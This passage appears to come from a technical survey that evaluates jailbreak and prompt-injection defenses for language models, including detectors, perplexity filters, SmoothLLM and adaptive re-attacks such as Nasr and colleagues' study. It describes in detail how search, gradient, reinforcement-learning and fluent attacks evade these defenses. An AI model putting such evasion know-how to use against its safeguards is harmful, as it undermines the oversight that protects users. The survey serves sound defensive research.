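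When an attacker splits a harmful request into separate questions, the defender can read more than one exchange. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a defense that retrieves related questions from other sessions and gives them to a classifier along with the current one. Questions that seem innocent separately may reveal a harmful plan when read together, but a toxicologist might ask the same questions in an ordinary week of work. The results show the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. On reworded inputs, a classifier with 14 billion parameters raised fewer false alarms than ones with 8 billion, but missed more harmful plans.

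### What retraining changes

Lowering a detector's threshold flags every request that scores between the new threshold and the old one. Retraining changes the scores, and it can raise them for one kind of attack while leaving them about the same for most harmless requests. For example, an attack written in an unusual code may score as low as ordinary questions but otherwise look nothing like them.

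In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a defender one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model wrote about a thousand similar attacks per strategy, and the team fine-tuned an input classifier on these and on harmless chats. They then set the threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been. The share of attacks that drew a harmful reply fell more than 240-fold for new attacks using the same strategies and more than 15-fold for variants the classifier had not seen. Refusals of harmless WildChat requests barely rose. Peng and colleagues inferred that the classifier had learned to recognize jailbreaks better "instead of just shifting the classification boundary".

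This is good evidence that a defense can block a known attack without causing many false refusals. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, because the team chose the variants in advance and no attacker searched for weaknesses in the retrained classifier. The low refusal rate may also be specific to WildChat, because the harmless training examples came from the same source as the test requests. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result.

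Nasr and colleagues are skeptical that training on a fixed collection of attacks protects against others. They point out that in image recognition, only the kind of adversarial training Mądry and colleagues used has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of change it searched for. Retraining can move the detector's boundary around attacks the defender has found, but whether this also helps against undiscovered attacks depends on how similar they are to the known ones.

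### Adversarial classification as a game

In the worked example, the attacker moves last. In spam filtering, the filter's developer can respond, and *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this contest as a game. The spammer gains something for each spam message delivered and loses something for each change to it, and will not alter a message so much that it no longer sells the product. The spammer's best strategy is therefore to find the change with the smallest loss that gets the message past the filter, and to make it only if that loss is less than the gain from delivery. The developer loses a little for each spam message that gets through and much more for each legitimate message blocked.

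Their starting point was a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word in a message. In one scenario the spammer could add up to 20 innocent words. In another the spammer could replace up to 20 words with synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates these changes. For each incoming message *x*′, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into *x*′ and adds up their probabilities:

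*P*(*x*′ arrives | spam) = sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over every *x* that the spammer would send as *x*′.

The table gives the results on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. Blocking a legitimate message is treated as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| Filter | Spammer's changes | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 94 | 2 |
| Plain | Added words | 481 | 2 |
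| Anticipating | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Plain | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipating | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

Adding words defeated the plain filter completely, but the anticipating filter recovered all of the lost detection and blocked fewer legitimate messages than before. Lowering the threshold alone would probably have blocked more of them, but the developer did more than that. The spammer's easiest changes were predictable, so the filter could recognize their results. It could also be more lenient with suspicious messages that weren't disguised, since a spammer would have disguised them.

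The result relies on assumptions that favor the defender. Each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, the spammer believes the filter is still the plain one, and the filter moves last. Dalvi and colleagues also simulated repeated play in the scenario with added words, and the two sides never settled. Words the spammer added became common in spam and stopped counting as signs of legitimate email. After the spammer dropped them, they began to count as such signs again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The anticipating filter still beat the plain one in every round.

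This game also assumes that the spammer knows the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, but relaxing it doesn't help the defender much. They gave efficient methods for an attacker to learn enough about a linear filter to evade it, and showed that the methods worked on real spam data.

### Tramèr's result on detecting altered pictures

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting attacked inputs and classifying them correctly are equivalent tasks, if one ignores computing time and a factor of two in the size of the attacker's changes. Many researchers working on images had assumed that detection was easier.

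In his setting, a detector is an image classifier that can also reject a picture. It is robust on a picture if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered version within a distance *ε*. Rejecting an unaltered picture counts as an error, so a detector cannot become robust by rejecting everything.

The theorem shows how to turn a detector that is robust at distance *ε* into a classifier that is robust at distance *ε*/2, without raising the error rate. The classifier runs the detector on the picture and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches for any picture within *ε*/2 of the original that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label.

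This works when the attacker has moved a picture *x* by at most *ε*/2. The search will find a picture that the detector accepts, because *x* itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever picture the search finds is at most *ε*/2 from the altered one, and so at most *ε* from *x*. The detector is robust at that distance, so any label it gives there is correct.

The search would take far too long for a neural network, so the construction is impractical, but Tramèr used it to check whether published claims were plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have a 5% error rate on clean images and to miss at most 19% of adaptive attacks at a false alarm rate of at most 20%. These errors add up to at most 44%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a distance of 4 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). By the theorem, a classifier with 56% robust accuracy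 at distance 2 would then exist, but the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. He concluded that a stronger attack could probably break the detector. For 12 of the 14 detectors he examined, the published claims implied classifiers much more robust than the best known.

There is also a construction in the other direction, from a classifier robust at *ε*/2 to a detector robust at *ε*, but it adds false alarms. The detector's accuracy on clean pictures is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off carries over as well. On their constructed task, a detector faces the same conflict as a classifier once the attacker may make changes twice as large. (Tramèr's text has half as large, apparently a slip, since his theorem implies twice.)

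The proof does not extend to jailbreaks, because it needs a distance for which two steps of *ε*/2 never add up to more than *ε*. Tramèr notes that even some attacks on images don't meet this condition, such as patches measured by the number of neighboring pixels they cover. Counting the edits to a prompt would give such a distance, but jailbreakers face no limit on edits.

The two kinds of detector also differ in what they can reject without penalty. An image detector may reject every altered picture, but a jailbreak detector that blocks every misspelled, translated or oddly worded prompt will refuse many people with harmless requests. Tramèr's result is a reason to doubt that detection is an easy solution, but it doesn't show how many false refusals a language model's defender must accept.

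### When no detector can avoid the cost

A limit that needs no distance between prompts comes from the overlap between attacks and harmless requests. Any detector blocks some set *B* of texts. Let *P*(*B*) be the share of harmless requests in that set, which is the false refusal rate, and *Q*(*B*) the share of attacks in it. Then

*Q*(*B*) − *P*(*B*) ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*),

where the total variation distance TV is the largest difference between *Q* and *P* over all possible sets of texts. If attackers could make this distance 10 percentage points, a detector that blocked 90% of attacks would have to refuse at least 80% of harmless requests.

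In the worked example, the distance between the two curves of scores is 68 points. The threshold of 1 achieves this (84% − 16%), and no other use of those scores would do better. But a score only summarizes a text, and another detector could detect differences between texts with the same score, so the distance between the two distributions of texts is at least 68 points and may be much larger.

Ball and colleagues proved a version of this limit that accounts for computing time. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, messages that are quick to write but take a set amount of computation to open. They constructed a model that opens such a puzzle and follows the harmful instruction inside. If secure time-lock puzzles exist, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell these prompts from harmless ones. A similar theorem covers filters on replies, including filters slower than the model,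 but only for a kind of harm that is hard to judge.

They concede that the models in their proofs are contrived. The theorems show that some models defeat every such filter, but don't establish whether commercial models do. The prompt theorem also doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model, or probes that read its activations. Still, a smaller gap in ability between filter and model does occur in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, so a small filter may fail to decode a message that the larger model it protects understands.

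An attacker can split a dangerous question into several that look harmless. Glukhov and colleagues proved that any defense that guarantees a limit on the dangerous information leaked across the replies must also withhold some useful information from harmless users, because the same facts serve both harmful and harmless uses. How much those users lose depends on how strict the limit is and how much the two uses overlap.

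The threshold argument shows only that if a defender keeps the same detector and an attacker can easily lower its scores, the defender must refuse more harmless requests to stop more attacks. A different detector may separate the same attacks from harmless requests better, so the argument does not establish the best achievable trade-off.

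## Twelve published defenses attacked again

Experiments are needed to measure how far an attacker can lower a real detector's scores. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests. The team, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the study at USENIX Security in 2026. Two of its members, Carlini and Tramèr, had helped break the image defenses.

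Only two of the 12 defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party. A defense against prompt injection can therefore rely on telling the user's words apart from everyone else's, which doesn't work against jailbreaks because the user is the attacker.

### The attackers and their budgets

The team chose among gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers based on what it expected to work best against each defense, so no defense faced all four.

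The team tested the two jailbreak defenses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It tested eight of the injection defenses on 80 attack scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent (a language model that can act through tools such as email) carries out tasks while an attacker tampers with what it reads. The search program could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario and needed only one success. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts on each test case and received the methods section of the paper describing the defense.

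These attackers often had access to information that a customer would not. In the attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers, the learning program's score drew on the model's probabilities for particular words, and the search program received the detector's confidence score when attacking detectors. The programs sometimes earned high scores without achieving anything harmful, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand.

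### Results by family

Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a static attack succeeded against these two defenses in as few as 1% of scenarios, while the search attack succeeded in over 95%. The third defense, RPO, adds a protective prompt found by optimization. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time, and gradient-based attacks 96% of the time.

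The 1% figure makes Spotlighting look more effective than it is. It comes from one model, MetaSecAlign 70B, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. The same static attack succeeded against that model only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made little difference even against the static attack, which succeeded in 30% of scenarios with no defense and 28% with Spotlighting.

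The second family trains the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, the jailbreak defense in this group, failed on 100% of HarmBench cases. StruQ failed in every case the team tried. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the search attack raised it to 96%.

The third family consists of detectors. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against each of Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard.

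The last two defenses depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret while it reads the suspicious text, and treats failure as a sign of tampering. The attack got past this check while making the guarded model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. A search attack on Llama 3.3 70B beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defense, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew it fully. Secrecy therefore helped, but most of the attacks succeeded despite it.

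These percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks, models and attackers differ. Nasr and colleagues also left out one promising kind of defense, used in systems such as CaMeL, where the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material, so planted text can't add steps. They skipped these systems because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and noted that such systems suit only some tasks. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), nobody yet knows whether defenses enforced outside the model withstand a strong, optimized attack. Fixing the plan early wouldn't stop a jailbreak, because the plan comes from the jailbreaker's own request.

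### The human contest

More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges on AgentDojo, covering ten models and five defenses. Contestants wrote the text to plant, watched the agent respond and learned whether the attack had worked. They knew neither which model they were attacking nor whether it had a defense. Even so, contestants succeeded at least once in every challenge.

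The search program attempted 29 of the contestants' scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all 29. This comparison favors the contestants, since hundreds of people might try a scenario and the program had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the program did.

The contest ran the same task on the same models with and without each defense, and the paper compares the share of submissions that succeeded. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, submissions succeeded at a higher rate against the defended model. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard. With MELON, success rates mostly fell. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, the rate fell from 11.1% to 0.4%.

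PromptGuard only blocks text, so it can hardly make a given submission more likely to succeed. The difference must come mainly from who submitted what. Beginners, and people who sent the same thing over and over, pulled the rate down. Successful contestants probably pushed it up, because the shortest working text in each challenge won $200 and so they had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions. Each defense also had only one task. The rates therefore reveal little about how strong a defense is, in either direction. (A few are listed as 0.0% despite the success in every challenge, perhaps because of rounding, or because they leave out attacks after which the agent failed to finish the user's task.)

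### What the study measured about harmless use

Nasr and colleagues write that the detectors already have more false positives than the other defenses, and cite an appendix table. For every combination of model and defense, that table gives utility, not false positive rates. Utility is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completes. The figures for two of the four models are below. The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, so its column is omitted.

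| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | Static attack success | Search attack success | GPT-5 Mini: utility | Search attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 76% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 75% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 61% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 66% | 71% |
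| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 42% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 49% |

PIGuard was relatively robust on Gemini, but it reduced the number of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 72 to 38. This drop is not a false refusal rate, because a task can involve several checks and one false alarm may be enough to make it fail. If every task needed five checks, a false alarm rate of about 12% per check would produce the whole drop. The team doubts that even PIGuard's partial robustness would survive tuning to an acceptable false positive rate.

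On Gemini, utility falls going down the table and attack success mostly falls with it, which looks like a trade-off. That pattern doesn't hold on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting has the lowest attack success and nearly the highest utility, so it dominates PIGuard. The paper's comment that prompting defenses add no robustness fits the Gemini results but is hard to reconcile with the fall in attack success from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Some of that fall may be luck, since the team reports high variance between runs of the search. The team also expects a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too.

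Neither pattern is a frontier, because the team ran each detector at one setting and never attacked again with a different threshold. The points therefore move only along the attack axis. The table covers only AgentDojo. For RPO and Circuit Breakers, the two defenses tested against jailbreaks, the team gives no figure for harmless requests.

Most of the successful attacks didn't need a huge number of queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Whether defenses should have to withstand an unlimited attacker is disputed, but the dispute matters less for defenses that fail after so few queries.

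### Other re-tests

An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result with weaker models and fuller access to them. It used white-box gradient attacks on eight injection defenses and got past each one in more than half of 100 test cases. The Protect AI detector flagged 61% of the original attacks but only 1% or 10% of the adapted ones, depending on the agent. The adapted attacks succeeded far more often against defended agents than the original attacks had against an undefended agent built on Llama 3 8B, where the success rate was 9%. Zhan and colleagues state that they did not assess the defenses' effect on normal use.

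Later results are less one-sided. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest attack success rate, averaged across defenses on a small model, rose from 21.7% under static attack to 41.8% under adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which were among the best defenses against static attacks. But the static figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive figure covers a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so the choice of cases may explain some of the rise.

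A weak attacker can also make a system look safe. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a ready-made attack broke 2 of the 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used. The paper's adaptive attacker broke 6 with a budget of only 25 queries. A developer who had run only the ready-made attack could have reported a 2.5% attack success rate and described the test as adaptive.

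*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attack program to test nine configurations meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. But a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Ball and colleagues' point about harm that is easy to judge probably explains this. The developer knows what the secret is, whereas no one can list every dangerous answer about chemistry.

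### One attempt or fifteen

In Nasr and colleagues' study, the static attack is a single fixed template, while the search program adapts and also gets up to 800 tries, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of adapting from the effect of more tries. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark that separates these effects. It has 21 scenarios, mostly planted instructions and leaks of private data, each with an automatic check for success. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attack and defend in every pairing, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests.

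A contest lasts up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender starts each round afresh. Scoring the same contests at different cutoffs changes only the number of rounds:

| Attacker's rounds | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
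| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Each percentage is the share of 315 contests that the attacker has won by that round. The curve was still rising at round 15. In their ICML conference abstract, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher final figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The curve is steep partly because the team revised its scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds.

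More rounds also give attackers more chances to succeed by luck, so a control experiment on three scenarios gave all attackers the same limit of 15 attempts. Those that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none of 36. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it suggests that learning from the defender's replies accounted for most of the attackers' success. Letting the defending model see the earlier rounds too, with the attacker's instructions unchanged, reduced attack success from 57% to 31%.

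In one experiment from the same project, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending model to distrust later material that contradicts the original task. Under live adaptive attack, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. On harmless tasks, a grader judged 22 of 30 replies helpful without the paragraph and 23 of 30 with it. Thirty replies per condition are too few to detect a small loss of helpfulness, but there was no sign of a large one.

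The other result comes from an open competition in which teams built defenses around the small open model gpt-oss-20b, and attackers had up to ten rounds. Attackers won 29.6% of contests against the organizers' basic defense and 8.5% against one team's entry. On ordinary tasks, the basic defense gave a helpful answer at the first attempt 97.1% of the time, and that team's entry did so 97.8% of the time. Across teams, security and usefulness were almost uncorrelated.

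On these figures, the entry is Pareto-better than the basic defense, and the attackers adapted as they went. The comparison is rough because the harmless tasks came from practice scenarios, possibly run on a different version of the entry, and were ordinary requests that weren't chosen to resemble attacks. Ten rounds is also a short attack compared with 800 queries.

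## Perplexity filters and smoothing

Many of the earliest jailbreak defenses were responses to a single attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. GCG is a search program that adds a string of about 20 tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until the model begins to comply. It needs the gradients of an open model, but its strings often worked on commercial chatbots too. The search is slow, taking about 256,000 queries per string with default settings, according to *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023).

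GCG's strings usually look like gibberish, and they tend to stop working when a few characters change. Perplexity filters block improbable text. Smoothing defenses make random changes to the prompt and check whether the model still complies. Neither detects harmful content directly, so a jailbreak written in ordinary sentences may get past both.

### How a perplexity filter works

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *t* tokens,

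perplexity = exp( −(1/*t*) × sum of log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) ),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

Because the formula averages over the whole prompt, fluent text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. If an attacker adds 20 tokens of nonsense with a perplexity of 8,000 to a 60-token request with a perplexity of 20, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 89, and fluent padding would lower it further. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) therefore also tests a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and blocks it if any chunk exceeds the threshold. In the example,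 a chunk inside the nonsense has a perplexity of about 8,000 however much padding surrounds it.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 except some that still contained GCG's harmless starting string.

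They also scored about 175,000 harmless prompts, and some had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. The high-perplexity prompts were often single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, odd symbols or languages other than English. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a one-letter typo raises GPT-2's perplexity from 137 for "This film is good" to 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

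GCG prompts are long because they add a string to a complete request, whereas many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. On held-out prompts, it caught 355 of 359 working GCG prompts. But it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

They report a combined score (F2) instead of a false refusal rate, but the rate can be estimated from their figures. A plain perplexity threshold of 400 caught nearly all the GCG prompts and flagged about 1% of some 26,000 harmless test prompts. The classifier that also used length flagged only one or two of the harmless prompts. These rates may understate false refusals in a chatbot's traffic, since only 4% of the harmless prompts came from people's conversations with a model and two thirds came from a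 single collection of training instructions.

Jain and colleagues found many more false alarms. They used each of five open models to compute the perplexity of its own prompts, and set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the requests in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. At most 1% of GCG prompts passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed one. The table shows what share of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a helpfulness benchmark, each filter flagged.

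| Scoring model | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The team called the loss of one harmless request in ten "untenable", but it had chosen the threshold without looking at harmless prompts, and a higher one would have flagged fewer of them. Later evidence suggests that with a well-chosen threshold, a perplexity filter can have both a high detection rate and few false refusals against a static GCG attack. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), perplexity under a one-billion-parameter model almost perfectly distinguished real users' WildChat queries from strings generated by a GCG-based method. Those strings were secret markers for identifying a model, not jailbreaks.

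### Fluent attacks on perplexity filters

Jain and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, in which they changed GCG's search to optimize for low perplexity as well as for making the model comply. The search could not do both well. At the highest weight on low perplexity that still left the attack useful, nearly all the strings passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the strings to ten tokens worked best. These strings jailbroke the model 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, so at most 32% did both.

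The team found this surprising because an attacker in image recognition can usually satisfy both aims easily. It thought the difference arose because programs that search over text are weak, and warned that they might improve quickly. Shortly before GCG appeared, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) had already constructed cases in which a successful attack string was guaranteed to exist, but the best attacks of the time failed to find it. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a defense is robust.

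Attacks that produce natural-looking text followed within months. Liu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues independently named theirs AutoDAN. Both attacks get past perplexity filters, according to *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023).

In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a different kind of readable attack, which puts several examples of compliance with harmful requests before the real request and searches for an effective combination of examples. The search needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients, and tries about a thousand candidates per run. They tested the attack on 50 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with three runs for each. With eight examples, it succeeded on 96% of requests according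 to a classifier that judged the replies, and on 100% according to a keyword check. Adding a plain perplexity filter changed neither figure.

Lowering the perplexity threshold cannot separate jailbreaks from harmless requests if the jailbreaks score no higher. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes examining individual tokens, which can locate a nonsense string more precisely, but a fluent jailbreak may contain no improbable tokens.

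Attack developers now assume that their prompts will face a perplexity filter. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) treats low perplexity as a strength of an attack, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) calls it "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy". The filter still makes nonsense strings useless as attacks, and it takes little computing to run. Jain and colleagues suggested sending flagged prompts to other defenses instead of rejecting them, so most harmless users with flagged prompts would not be refused.

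### SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues started from GCG's other weakness. When they changed 10% of the characters in its strings at random, the attack success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of change, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Their defense, SmoothLLM, works in four steps:

1. The system makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly changes a share *q* of the characters in each. It can insert characters, replace scattered ones or replace a continuous block.
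2. The model answers every copy.
3. An automatic judge decides whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the system returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the other answers.

Under the fourth step, the user receives a harmful answer if the attack wins the vote. With a reliable judge, the system could withhold every harmful answer, and the vote would be unnecessary. Voting makes more sense with a crude judge, such as one that looks for a particular phrase.

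Let *α* be the probability that a randomly changed copy defeats the attack. A tie counts as a win for the defense, as the proof in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes explicit, so with ten copies at least five must defeat the attack:

probability that the defense holds = sum from *t* = 5 to 10 of C(10, *t*) × *α*ᵗ × (1 − *α*)¹⁰⁻ᵗ,

where C(10, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of ten.

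| Chance that one copy defeats the attack | Chance that the defense holds, *N* = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.99% |
| 0.7 | 95.3% |
| 0.5 | 62.3% |
| 0.3 | 15.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.16% |

Adding copies to the vote increases the advantage of whichever side is already ahead. Going from 10 copies to 20 raises the defense's chance of success from 95% to 98% when *α* is 0.7, but lowers it from 15% to 5% when *α* is 0.3.

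For a GCG string, *α* is high because a few wrong characters ruin it. A readable jailbreak still makes sense with a few typos, so *α* may be only 0.1, in which case the defense fails more than 99% of the time. More noise would raise *α*, but the model must still be able to understand harmless requests with the same noise added. SmoothLLM works only if attacks are more fragile than ordinary text, so attackers can get around it by writing jailbreaks in ordinary text.

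### Results and costs of SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2 when it used more than six copies and scattered replacements. Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in readable text. PAIR's success rate fell 29-fold on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. Averaged over four models, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

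The team also tried an adaptive version of GCG. Random character changes give the attacker no usable gradient, so the team attacked a substitute that added noise inside the model, then tried the resulting strings on SmoothLLM. They worked no better than strings made for the undefended model. This is weak evidence of robustness because the attack still looked only for nonsense strings, the kind most vulnerable to random changes. Athalye and colleagues overcame similar randomness in image defenses by averaging gradients over many random draws.

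Zheng and colleagues adapted their search to prefer combinations of examples that still work after random changes. Against SmoothLLM on Llama 2, the attack with eight examples succeeded at least about 80% of the time for all three kinds of change and at every noise level tested, from 5% to 20%. The attack succeeded less often as the noise increased, especially with fewer examples, so smoothing does make the attacker's task harder. The paper also reports that the attack broke guard prompts, which tell the model to be careful.

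The noise worsens answers to harmless prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies with 5% noise reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. More noise lowered accuracy further. These figures measure accuracy rather than false refusals, since a model that misreads a noisy question usually gives a wrong answer instead of refusing. The damage is probably greatest for code and arithmetic, where a single changed character can matter. Perplexity filters also tend to flag code and arithmetic prompts.

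The developer also needs more compute, because the model has to answer every copy. With scattered replacements and 10% noise, just two copies cut static GCG's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

Robey and colleagues report that one variant removed the loss of quality on an instruction-following test and kept robustness about the same. The variant treats a prompt as an attack only if every noisy copy produces a jailbreak, and otherwise returns the model's answer to the original prompt. But under the rule as they describe it, if a GCG prompt fails on the noisy copies, the defense would return the model's answer to the unaltered prompt, which is the version that works. It is hard to see how the variant could then be as robust as the original defense.

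### What SmoothLLM's certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that a defense withstands every attack of a specified kind. SmoothLLM's certificate covers "*k*-unstable" attack strings, which fail exactly when *k* or more of their characters change. Under that assumption, *α* is the probability that at least *k* of the random changes fall within the string.

The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the adversarial string. With 10% noise, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters in each copy of the prompt, about nine of them in the string. If changing five characters in the string is enough to break the attack (*k* = 5), the attack fails on about 99% of copies, and the majority vote almost certainly blocks it. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a few changed characters break the attack. That isn't true of fluent jailbreaks, so the certificate doesn't cover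 them.

The assumption is not strictly true even of the attack it was meant for. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured success rates on Llama 2 and Vicuna as they changed more and more characters. Success fell steeply but did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, they fitted the curve

success rate after *k* changes ≈ 0.292 × exp(−0.376*k*) + 0.013,

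which levels off at 1.3%.

They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most *ε* once *k* or more characters of its string have changed. This gives

*α* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × probability that at least *k* characters of the string change.

In the paper's worked example, an organization accepts an *ε* of 5%, which requires a *k* of 6 on the fitted curve. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character string and 10% noise, *α* is at least about 0.93. Ten copies are then more than enough to meet the organization's target of a 95% chance that the defense holds.

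This certificate is more realistic, but *ε* comes from measurements of known attacks, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt to the random copies. They note that PAIR would need a higher *k* than GCG for the same *ε*. If an attacker found a prompt that survived the changes 90% of the time, *ε* would be 0.9, and the defense success rate guaranteed by the same formula would fall below 0.2%. The certificate therefore applies to attacks that behave like the ones already measured, and is more a forecast than a guarantee against an adversary. The tests covered only models with 7 billion parameters.

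### Erase-and-check

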